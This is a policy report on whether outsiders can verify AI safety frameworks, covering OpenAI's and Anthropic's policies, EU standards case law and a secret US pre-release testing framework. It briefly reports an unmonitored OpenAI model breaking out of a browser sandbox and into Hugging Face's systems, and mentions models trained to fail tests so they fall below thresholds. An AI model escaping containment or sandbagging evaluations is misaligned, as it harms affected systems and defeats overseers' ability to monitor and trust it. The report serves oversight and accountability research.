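# Can outsiders verify AI safety frameworks? Openness, auditing and trust across companies and jurisdictions

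## What is being checked, and by whom

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer states which severe risks it tests its models for, what results trigger action, and what it will then do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research group GovAI. Others followed after the AI Seoul Summit, a 2024 meeting of governments and companies, and Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted twelve in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The titles differ (preparedness framework, responsible scaling policy, frontier safety framework), but the documents serve much the same purpose. "Frontier" means the most capable AI systems at a given time.

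Companies write their own safety frameworks, and other people have begun to rely on them. Stelling and colleagues list several groups that could use outside assessments of these frameworks: regulators who want to know whether a framework meets legal requirements, investors judging their exposure, firms that build products on someone else's model and inherit its risks, and civil society groups looking for gaps to campaign on. Almost none of these people work inside the company, so they need some other way to find out whether it follows its framework.

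### Inside a framework

In the model that Stelling and colleagues take from aviation, nuclear power and banking, a complete framework has four parts. The company explains how it looks for dangers, including ones nobody has listed yet, states how much risk it will accept, specifies its safeguards, and sets out who makes decisions and who checks the decision-makers. An if-then rule links the accepted level of risk to the safeguards. If a model's measured capability passes a certain threshold, the safeguards must reach a matching level, and if they cannot, the company pauses.

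OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, addresses "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three capabilities that could lead to such harm: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and speeding up AI research. It tracks a capability only if the capability could plausibly lead to severe harm, OpenAI can measure it, and the harm would be both new compared with what existing tools allow and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

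OpenAI sets two thresholds for each capability. A model reaches "High" when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, for instance by helping a novice with basic technical training to make a known biological threat. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before release. A model reaches "Critical" when it creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent, and the safeguards must then be in place during development too. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

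The rules had their first Critical case in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. One way to reach that threshold is to find and exploit flaws unknown to a program's makers, in many well-defended real systems, without human help. In *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, OpenAI said it had concluded that Astra met the threshold. The model had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, and in expert-led trials it had broken out of a hardened browser and run commands on the underlying machine. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release, added safeguards, judged them sufficient, and released Astra on 3 September with its *Safety overview* (2026).

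OpenAI's rule calls for a halt, but OpenAI describes only a partial one. It paused certain training for two weeks after a separate security incident, held its largest run for longer, until 28 August, and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Whether this satisfied the rule depends on whether the threshold counted as crossed on 7 August or 1 September, when OpenAI had specified safeguards meeting the Critical standard, and what it counts as development. A careful reader of the public documents can raise the question, but would probably need internal records to answer it.

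### Standards, laws and pledges

A standard is a written set of requirements meant to apply to many organisations, whoever wrote it. AI companies cite ISO 27001, for example, which covers information security. The practical difference from a framework is that a developer cannot rewrite ISO 27001 alone but can amend its own framework whenever its own procedure allows. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its Preparedness Framework, though it was still applying the 2025 thresholds when it released Astra.

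Both the EU and California now have legislation that refers to safety frameworks, but companies keep their legal duties somewhat separate from their own policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is labelled "voluntary", and the company uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go further. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices line up with the California and EU rules, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Anyone who asks whether a developer "complied" therefore has to specify which document they mean.

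A voluntary pledge is a public promise, often a few lines long, with no thresholds and no procedure for carrying it out. Frameworks also began as voluntary, and the line between the two is not always clear. Anthropic's policy includes commitments about what the company will publish and who will review it, but not everything in the policy is a binding rule. It also provides for a "roadmap" of goals that Anthropic says are not hard commitments, and it makes recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow on its own.

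### Verification, evaluation and audit

Verification means confirming whether a specific claim or requirement is true or met. Did the company run the tests it promised, by the date it promised? Evaluation means judging whether a system or practice is good enough. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, separate the two activities, although they use "evaluation" more loosely, for any measurement or analysis of a system or the organisation running it. (AI engineers also call a single capability test an evaluation, or "eval".)

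A company can pass verification, which checks whether it kept its commitments, when it should fail evaluation, which checks whether those commitments are adequate. Suppose a company promises to monitor every training run of any model above a certain capability level, and an inspector confirms from the logs that it did. Meanwhile, a model just below that level, which the company had underestimated, escapes its test environment and gets into another firm's servers. The company kept every rule but was still unsafe because it set the threshold too high.

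Something close to this happened in 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI explains in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on the internal deployments and frontier training runs it considered riskiest, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. According to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the model ran unmonitored because the company had underestimated it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI has since widened the monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The episode shows that a danger arose outside the area OpenAI had chosen to monitor, though it does not establish that the company had kept all its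 rules.

Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to its policy (Anthropic, 2026). In the October 2024 entry, it admitted finishing a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, which is a plain failure of verification. Anthropic judged the risk minimal, said the delay had produced better tests, and lengthened the interval to six months. Its reasoning may well be right, but the company was judging its own lapse and then loosened the rule, and the log gives outsiders little evidence for checking that judgment.

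Anthropic's current policy provides for verification and evaluation separately. To verify compliance, a third party is to review about once a year whether the company followed its main procedural commitments, with a focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Evaluation is done by outside reviewers of the company's Risk Reports, its periodic accounts of how dangerous its models are, who comment on the reasoning and the overall level of risk. Anthropic commits to this second review only if a report covers a model able to automate AI research and is so heavily redacted that a public reader can't judge its conclusions, or if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, requests the review.

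An audit is verification and evaluation by an outside party, based on non-public information. Audits vary a good deal in depth, and Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to grade how much confidence an audit's findings deserve. Evaluation is harder than verification. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil society group, warns in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that tests often fail to measure what assessors intend, and that experts have reached little agreement on which risks matter most.

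### The parties and their view

Developers see the most, though not every employee sees everything. Anthropic commits to giving unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 staff and a lightly redacted version to everyone with regular clearance. But developers are not independent, because the company that wants to ship a model also decides whether it is safe to ship. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early.

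Standards bodies see the drafts, comments and committee arguments behind a standard, but they do not ordinarily see what happens inside any one developer.

Contracts determine what private auditors and assessors can see. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant access through one-off agreements whose terms the public rarely learns, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Several of the paper's authors work at organisations that carry out such assessments, so they have a stake in the case for more of them. A newer arrangement gives outsiders continuing, staff-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, introduces Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as embedded assessors of this kind. The protocols cover a secure on-site environment, discussions with employees, and publication.

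Government institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some models before release. They mainly see the model itself, and less of how the company makes decisions. Brundage and colleagues credit both institutes with finding safety problems that developers fixed before launch. Regulators, by contrast, see what a statute or code entitles them to see.

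The public can examine published documents and released products, and most third-party assessment relies on the same material. Brundage and colleagues think this material is too limited to support real assurance, since it seldom shows the exact conditions of a test or whether a company softened an unwelcome result. They expect it to become even less adequate, partly because developers may use their most dangerous systems only internally.

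### Four layers of openness

Inspectability is how far outsiders can see four things: the text of the rules, how people drafted them, the evidence of compliance, and the findings of any check. It has nothing to do with whether a company releases its models for anyone to download. Each layer can be open or closed on its own:

- Text: anyone can read OpenAI's Preparedness Framework online, thresholds included.
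- Drafting: Anthropic posts marked-up comparisons of successive versions of its policy, which reveal what changed between them but not the drafts in between.
- Evidence: Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, is public in redacted form, so an outside reader gets part of the evidence.
- Findings: OpenAI announced its conclusion that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

The Astra case shows that a company can be more open about one layer than another. OpenAI published the text and the finding in full, but it released only summaries and selected results from the evidence, some of them from a benchmark it had built internally. Openness also varies by audience. An external reviewer may be able to read a passage that Anthropic redacts for the public, and a company could in principle show a regulator everything while publishing nothing.

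### The argument for openness

People who want these layers open usually hope to gain more than the ability to inspect them. Their argument has five premises. Each could be true even if the next is false, so the following sections test them separately.

1. Outsiders can check rules that they can read. The premise links the text of a rule to checkability, the property that lets a competent outsider, given the evidence, say whether a company met the requirement.
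2. Checkable rules let outsiders verify compliance. For this they need the evidence as well as the rule, and someone with the skill and the standing to examine it.
3. Verification earns warranted trust, which is trust that the evidence justifies. People can also simply feel trust, and a company may enjoy plenty of that without any verification at all.
4. Trust leads others to adopt the framework. Anthropic has said that it published its policy partly as an example for other companies to draw on when writing their own.
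5. An open framework carries over to other jurisdictions, so that a regulator or customer in one country can rely on rules, evidence or audit verdicts from another. Anthropic's policy includes a call for countries to harmonise their governance of AI, standards of evidence included, to avoid a race to the bottom.

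## Whether outsiders can read a standard and see how it was written

Anyone can read Anthropic's or OpenAI's safety framework for free, but each company alone decides what goes into it. Consumer groups and trade unions sit on the committee that writes European AI standards, but the public normally has to buy the finished text and cannot see the committee's papers. The EU's highest court has ruled several times on whether people have a right to read such standards, so Europe is a good case for examining public access to both the text and the drafting process.

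These standards support the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. They cover "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring or law enforcement, rather than the catastrophic risks that safety frameworks address. The European Commission has endorsed a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, the kind OpenAI and Anthropic make. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, the code lacks a legal benefit that only harmonised standards bring.

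### How a standard gains legal force

Since 1985, the EU has generally limited its product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards. A harmonised standard is one that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request to supply those details. Two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, handle AI through a joint committee called JTC 21, which they set up in June 2021. Both are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN. The process has six steps:

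1. The Commission requests standards and specifies which parts of the law they must cover. It made its first request on AI in 2023 and replaced it in 2025. The request covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.
2. Experts from the national bodies write a draft. Commission officials attend the meetings and explain the law, but do not write the text. An annex matches the standard's clauses to the legal provisions they serve.
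3. CEN and CENELEC open the draft to public comment through their national members, who then vote on the final text.
4. The Commission assesses whether the standard does what the law requires.
5. If satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. It publishes a reference to the standard there, but not the text.
6. A company that follows the cited standard gains a presumption of conformity. Authorities must treat the company as meeting the legal requirements that the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise.

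*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes the presumption as a shift in the burden of evidence. A company that follows a standard can point to a shared method that the Commission has already accepted. Otherwise, each company would have to invent its own proof of compliance and defend it line by line, and each assessor would have to make sense of it. If the annex in step 2 matches the standard's clauses to the law only vaguely, the presumption is weak and companies face more risk of litigation.

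The European Commission's assessment of standards is substantive. It told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI standards in February 2025. They used a checklist that covers, for example, whether tests are reproducible and whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices. They found problems with the standards' level of detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. The Commission had also rejected an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, as a substitute because it defines risk differently from the AI Act. After a standard is cited, national governments and the European Parliament can still formally object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

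### Why the Court opened the text

EU law treats harmonised standards as voluntary because a company may prove compliance in other ways. On that view, a standard is a private publication that its publisher can charge for. The Court of Justice has moved away from this view in stages.

The first major step was *James Elliott Construction* (2016), which arose from an Irish building dispute. *Is it really all about the money*, a commentary on the case law, reports that the Court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects. Private bodies write the standards, but the Court stressed the Commission's control over the process. The Commission must subject the work to "detailed monitoring" and confirm that the final drafts comply before it publishes the references. The case did not settle whether the public could read the standards for free.

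In 2018, two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for four standards that supported EU rules on toys and chemicals. The Commission refused because the European standards body CEN held copyright in them, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal. On 5 March 2024, the Court of Justice overturned that judgment and annulled the refusal (*Public.Resource.Org*, C-588/21 P).

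Alexandru Soroiu's *The Fall of The Great Paywall for EU Harmonised Standards* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) explains the Court's reasoning. The Court first noted that the Commission initiates, finances and supervises the work on a standard, then decides whether to cite it, which makes it part of EU law. The Court then considered legal effects. Some laws make a particular standard compulsory. Others leave it optional, but the presumption of conformity is so valuable, and the alternatives so costly, that companies may find it "difficult, or even impossible" to do anything else. In both cases the standard sets out people's rights and obligations, and someone may need to read it to check that a product complies with the law.

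The Court then relied on the principles that the rule of law requires free access to the law and that openness lets citizens hold decision-makers accountable. It concluded that an overriding public interest justified disclosure, even if it harmed the standards bodies' commercial interests.

The groups had also argued that a text that is part of the law cannot be copyrighted. The Court did not decide this, because the groups won on the public-interest argument alone. CEN and CENELEC therefore maintained that their copyright was intact and could still limit what readers did with a released document, as Euronews (2024) reported, while the groups' lawyers predicted "a full reset" of the system. Soroiu thought the Court's reasoning implied more than access on request. If citizens must be able to find out what the law is without extra effort, the EU should publish harmonised standards in full in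 the Official Journal.

In April 2026 the Court endorsed free access but did not require publication. Case C-155/24 concerned a Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking. An EU directive limits the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide in cigarette smoke, and prescribes measurement methods from ISO, the international standards organisation. The EU had never published those methods in the Official Journal. A Rotterdam court had found the ISO method inadequate because it takes too little account of how smokers block part of the filter. The foundation wanted the authorities to use a different method.

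According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), the foundation must be able to check cigarettes against the prescribed methods, so its access to the standards must be "general, effective, without charge and non-discriminatory". The EU must pay for that access when it imposes obligations through international standards to protect interests such as health, particularly if the standards are under copyright. But the foundation had already seen the standards. Under the operative part of the Court's judgment, *Nederlandse Voedsel- en Warenautoriteit and Others* (2026), people who have had access to the official text cannot demand another method merely because the Official Journal never printed it.

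The foundation could read the rule and argue that it was bad, but the cigarettes still had to be measured by it. Someone who reads an AI standard and finds it too weak will be in a similar position. They can say so publicly, but a company that follows the standard keeps its presumption of conformity unless an authority shows that it falls short of the law or the Commission withdraws the citation.

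Copyright no longer gives the Commission a sufficient reason to refuse a request for a cited standard, although CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and CENELEC welcome Court of Justice judgment confirming the current approach* (2026) correctly notes that the Court again "does not pronounce itself on the existence or not of copyright". The 2026 case was about standards that a directive makes compulsory, but the 2024 judgment treated compulsory and formally voluntary standards alike, so the four conditions for access probably apply to AI standards too. The Court did not say whether a website that only lets people read standards on screen would meet those conditions.

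### What readers actually get

The standards bodies have interpreted the judgments narrowly. After the 2024 ruling, national bodies set up reading platforms that offered only the four standards in the case, according to IBF Solutions, a firm that sells product-safety software. The platforms have grown since then but still don't cover most harmonised standards. *The end of the “paywall” for standards?*, by KAN, a German commission on workplace safety and standards, gives DIN's figures for early 2026. CEN and CENELEC were responsible for 24,982 European standards, of which 3,614 were harmonised. DIN had made 446 of the harmonised standards free to read, or about 12%.

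DIN lets people read these standards online but charges for a licence to download or print them. Sweden's standards institute, SIS, also limits its free service. Its *Portal for read-only access to national adoptions of specific harmonized European standards* is for registered users, covers selected standards and asserts copyright over all of them. People can also request harmonised standards from the Commission under the EU's rules on access to documents, as the European Commission (2024) acknowledged in an October decision.

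Researchers can look up what a clause requires by reading a standard on screen, but this is much less convenient if they want to compare the whole standard with a company's documents, send a copy to a colleague or track changes between editions. The platform has an eighth of the harmonised standards, which is hard to describe as "general" access, even if people can ask the Commission for the rest.

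EN 18286:2026, the first standard cited under the AI Act, covers quality management systems, the internal procedures by which a company controls how it builds and maintains its products. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes it as a framework for governance, life-cycle control and documentation. The standard applies across sectors and supports Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI to have such a system.

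CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. It took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it through Implementing Decision 2026/2274. In the three months between, companies could buy the standard and start applying it. But on the Commission's reading of the case law, the public had no right to see it for free during that time, because a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites it.

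The price depends on the country. DIN (2026) advertised the German edition from €149.80 before the citation. Estonia's standards body, EVS (2026), charged €32.24 for a copy and from €2.48 to browse the text, and it was still charging after the citation. Anyone can now request EN 18286 from the Commission, which would find it hard to refuse after *Public.Resource.Org*. It is unclear whether any national body has added the standard to its free reading platform. Readers therefore have a strong legal claim to free access, but an ordinary reader who searches for the standard may still find only copies for sale.

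### Who was in the room

People who can read a finished standard still learn little about how it was written. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates corporate lobbying, identified 143 participants in JTC 21. More than half came from companies or consultancies, 16% from academia and 9% from civil society. The group asked the Commission whether such a closed process allowed enough democratic control.

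In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (January 2025), the European Commission said more than 200 experts were registered and acknowledged that industry was in the majority, which it considered reasonable for highly technical work. Minutes and participant lists existed, but the Commission said that data protection and copyright prevented their release to the public. Anyone interested could apply to take part through their national standards body.

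People who join can read the papers but have to accept the confidentiality rules. Under CEN and CENELEC's regulations, working documents should not leave the bodies involved in the work. Their code of conduct also bars participants who use information from outside the official minutes from naming other participants or their employers without consent. So a consumer group that influences a clause may be unable to tell the public which company opposed it.

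In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes and working documents, and to ensure that consultants disclosed their clients. It proposed rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, which advise on policy and legislation. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September.

The European Commission replied in February 2026 with a legal argument and several practical ones. It argued that *Public.Resource.Org* gave the public access to standards because of their legal effects, that a draft has no such effects until the Commission cites it, and that minutes never become law. It added that releasing preparatory material would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests, so it had to refuse access.

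The legal argument is reasonable but not conclusive. In an April letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman pointed out that the Court had taken no position on drafting documents. One of the Court's two principles, that openness lets citizens hold decision-makers accountable, seems to apply at least as well to the drafting stage, when people can still change the text.

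The practical arguments are weaker. The Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that the department in charge did not receive the minutes directly or hold documents showing experts' affiliations. But five officials in that department's AI Act compliance unit can log in to the platform where JTC 21 keeps its files, and the Commission had said in January 2025 that the minutes are uploaded there after each meeting. The Commission says that CEN and CENELEC hold these documents, so in effect outsiders cannot get the minutes by asking the Commission, even though its officials can read them. The platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, so even the Commission's officials cannot use it to find out who employs the experts.

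The Commission also rejected the comparison with expert groups, because those groups' conflict-of-interest rules would exclude companies that make AI systems, and standards work needs those companies' expertise. This is a good reason not to copy the rules, but publishing the names of experts' employers would not exclude anyone. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess its effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

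Closed records have already made a dispute about JTC 21's membership hard to resolve. The committee launched a survey of its members in March 2025, and the Commission reports that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. This is nearly the opposite of Corporate Europe Observatory's count, and of the Commission's own statement two months before the survey began. The discrepancy may have an innocent explanation. The committee's membership could have changed, some members may not have answered, and some "independents" could be consultants, whom Corporate Europe Observatory grouped with industry. Outsiders can't check these explanations because the results are on the members-only platform.

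Consumer and small-business groups also take part in the process. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for EN 18286. The European consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, and says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that it contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The EU helps fund this involvement, with average annual grants of €1.37 million to ANEC and €1.65 million to Small Business Standards for all their standards work. The public can also comment on drafts, and a trade union confederation coordinates a free JTC 21 newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers when the Commission replied.

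The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026, finding no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to involve civil society more. But she stressed that transparency matters in drafting measures that play such a large part in carrying out EU law, and she suggested ways for the Commission to encourage CEN and CENELEC to be more open. The decision supports the Commission's oversight, but it does not make the minutes or the list of affiliations public.

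### Who pays if reading is free

Standards bodies have a serious argument for charging, because drafting takes years of committee work and sales help cover the cost. Soroiu, who favours publication, concedes in Verfassungsblog that free access could discourage these bodies from drafting standards if nobody compensates them. Many European standards also copy ISO standards in whole or in part, so CEN and CENELEC do not own all the rights to them, and compensating every rights holder could be very expensive for the EU.

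So far, though, there is little sign of financial damage. The managing director of DIN's publishing arm told KAN that the 2024 ruling had not yet hurt its finances. That is partly because the standards bodies have opened so little, so it is weak evidence about what full access would do. Harmonised standards make up only about 14% of CEN and CENELEC's catalogue, and the bodies could go on selling the rest. But the loss could exceed 14% of sales if harmonised standards sell unusually well, which is plausible because companies need them to gain the presumption of conformity.

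Standards bodies in several countries have found sources of income other than selling standards. Slovenia's economy ministry now partly funds the national standards institute from taxes so that the public can read harmonised standards for free. The British, French and Spanish bodies earn most of their money from certification, test marks and training, and began doing so before the ruling. DIN has tried "sponsored access", in which a ministry or trade association pays for a standard that it wants people to use. It is also developing an AI assistant that answers questions about standards. ETSI, the third European standards body, lets anyone download its standards for free, according to SESEC's *Standardization Platform*. A recognised European body can evidently operate without a paywall, but CEN and CENELEC might still need new funding to switch.

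Some of these alternatives have drawbacks. DIN has stayed out of certification because it fears that certifying would compromise its role as a neutral moderator, and a sponsor might favour the standards that suit its members. Public funding avoids the commercial conflict, and the EU already gives CEN and CENELEC grants to develop the AI standards. Paying for free access to EN 18286 and later AI standards would be a fairly small extension of that funding, and the 2026 judgment gives the EU a strong legal reason to do so.

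## When keeping the rules secret is defended

Anyone who pays can read European AI standards. In August 2026 the US government finished rules for testing advanced AI models before release, but planned to show the rules only to participating companies. Officials have briefly defended this secrecy, but there is a stronger case for it.

### What secrecy could protect

Thresholds are the hardest case because they are part of the rule. Suppose US agencies decide to review any model that can do slightly more than they believe a rival state's hackers can do. Anyone who read that threshold could work out the agencies' estimate of the rival. A threshold based on what banks or power grids can withstand would likewise give attackers an idea of how good the defences are. This argument applies to the text layer, and it supports hiding a part of the rule that depends on secret knowledge, but not thresholds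 in general. For example, OpenAI has published the cyber threshold that Astra met, and attackers already knew that such abilities would be useful.

A published threshold could also help developers game the rules. A company that knows the exact cut-off could test its model with weak tools, or train it to fail certain tasks, so that it scores just below. But developers, who have the motive to cheat, usually need to know the threshold so that they can plan. Hiding it from journalists, academics and rival firms doesn't stop a developer that knows it from gaming it, and makes it less likely that anyone will notice.

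The case for hiding test items is much stronger. AI companies train their models on huge amounts of text from the internet. If a test's questions and answers appear online, a model may absorb them in training and later recall an answer instead of working it out, so it looks more capable than it is. A company could also train a model to refuse or fail the published items. That error is more worrying in a test of dangerous abilities, because the model would look safe but still have the ability. In cyber tests, an item based on an unpatched flaw in real software is also a set of instructions for an attack. These reasons all concern the evidence layer. They support hiding the items, the answers and probably the transcripts of a model's attempts, which would reveal both, but they give no reason to hide which abilities the government tests for or what happens to a model that has them.

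Trade secrets are also found mostly in the evidence rather than in the rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), companies that let the government examine a model may face probing questions about its architecture, its training data and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The answers would be valuable to competitors. Some findings could reveal the same information and might need redaction. But a rule that officials write for many companies shouldn't contain any one company's secrets, unless they have copied a confidential test into it.

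National security could also justify withholding findings temporarily. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, the White House saw a window in which American companies and agencies could use advanced AI to fix software flaws before adversaries had similar tools. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told a conference in September 2026 that the US and its allies were "buying time for our systems to become more secure", CyberScoop reported. If the government announced that a certain model could break into a certain kind of system, spies would learn which model to steal and criminals would learn where to look for flaws. That is a good reason to delay publishing a finding until companies have fixed the flaws, but not to hide the review procedure, which doesn't mention any particular flaw.

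Officials may also want privacy while they draft the rules, so that they can give frank advice and change their minds. This argument applies to the drafts and the discussions about them, and is much weaker once the text is final.

### The order and the framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its text is public, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave several departments and agencies 60 days to complete two tasks. One was to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify. The other task was to design a voluntary framework with AI developers,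 through which a developer could:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- help the government choose those partners, who get early access in order to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The same section of the order rules out reading it as authority for a mandatory licence.

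The order classifies the benchmarking process. It probably classifies the threshold too, but the wording is ambiguous because "classified" describes the process and the threshold comes later in the sentence. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) treats both as classified. The voluntary framework is a separate document, which the order neither classifies nor requires anyone to publish.

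On 3 August, a White House official told Axios that the framework had been "complete by the deadline". The official added that things being unclassified didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, White House staff went over the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Three sources told Axios that the White House did not plan to release it (Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026)).

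Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from unnamed people who attended these meetings or heard about them. Their accounts appear mainly in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) and in a Fortune newsletter by Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. The table compares these accounts with the public order.

| | Public text of the order | Press accounts of the framework |
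|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a threshold of cyber capability, with no figure given | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, with neither term clearly defined |
| Open models | No exemption in the section on testing | Exempt, with no restriction after release |
| Who decides | The NSA director designates covered models, after consulting other officials | Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review |
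| Length of review | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | 30 days before release, using a version close to the final one |
| Security | "Appropriate" rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
| Trusted partners | Developers and the government choose them together | Names unknown, as is whether foreign governments could qualify |

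An open model, or open-weight model, is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. The exemption for these models is among the better-supported claims, because Politico also reported it (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Other claims are hard to interpret. The order is about cyber capabilities, but "national security risks" could include help with biological weapons, so the framework may cover more models than the order required. The limit on "employees" is also ambiguous. Nolan takes it to mean the developer's own staff, which would restrict how a company uses its unreleased model during the review. If it means government staff, it is an ordinary security precaution.

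The press has also misreported the public order. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that companies would give the government access at least 30 days before a model reached the public. Under the order, 30 days is the maximum, and the period ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Readers can catch this mistake because the order is in the Federal Register, but they can't catch a similar one about the framework or find out whether the framework changed the timing.

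### The attempt to obtain the text

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which entitles the public to government records unless an exemption applies. It sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products and which customers can have them, without oversight from Congress or the public. Protect Democracy later narrowed its request to the framework's text, the list of trusted partners, the legal authority for the scheme, and the terms for joining a related clearinghouse.

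On 30 October, the government refused to release any of this. It had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld them all, according to *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an article on the small news site Bot Mutiny. The article describes the government's letter and its index of the records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal and adds that it came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. As of early November, the government had published none of the framework.

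The index lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, and cites three exemptions for it. Exemption 1 covers classified information, Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects, and Exemption 5 covers internal deliberations and legal advice. The government did not cite Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets.

Exemption 1 is hard to reconcile with the official's August remark, which implied that the framework was unclassified. Perhaps a few passages contain secrets, such as the threshold. But FOIA requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from the exempt passages, and the government says it can't separate anything. Exemption 5 seems a poor fit for rules that officials had already gone over with Meta and Nvidia, unless the 31 July document was still a draft. A judge can test these claims by reading the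 seven pages in private.

The administration's other stated reasons for secrecy cover only part of what it refuses to disclose. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety* reports that the White House argues parts of the evaluation have to stay secret and that national security tests could contain classified information. Both points may well be true, but they apply only to the tests and don't justify keeping companies outside the meeting from knowing what "state-of-the-art" means.

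Government test findings have also become harder to see. In May, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had already published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek, agreed to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources said officials told CAISI in June to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order, as relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

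### Who objects, and to what

More than two dozen organisations with differing views on how strictly to regulate AI have asked the government to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a nonprofit that favours enforceable federal rules, led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also signed. The signatories accept that the government may need to withhold parts for confidentiality or national security, but ask for the "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details".

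Most of that request holds up against the arguments for secrecy, but the operational details may not. The Congressional Research Service warns that a government store of sensitive model data could become a target for attackers, and describing where the models are and who can open them would help a thief. The government could remove those details and still publish the definitions, deadlines and criteria for choosing partners.

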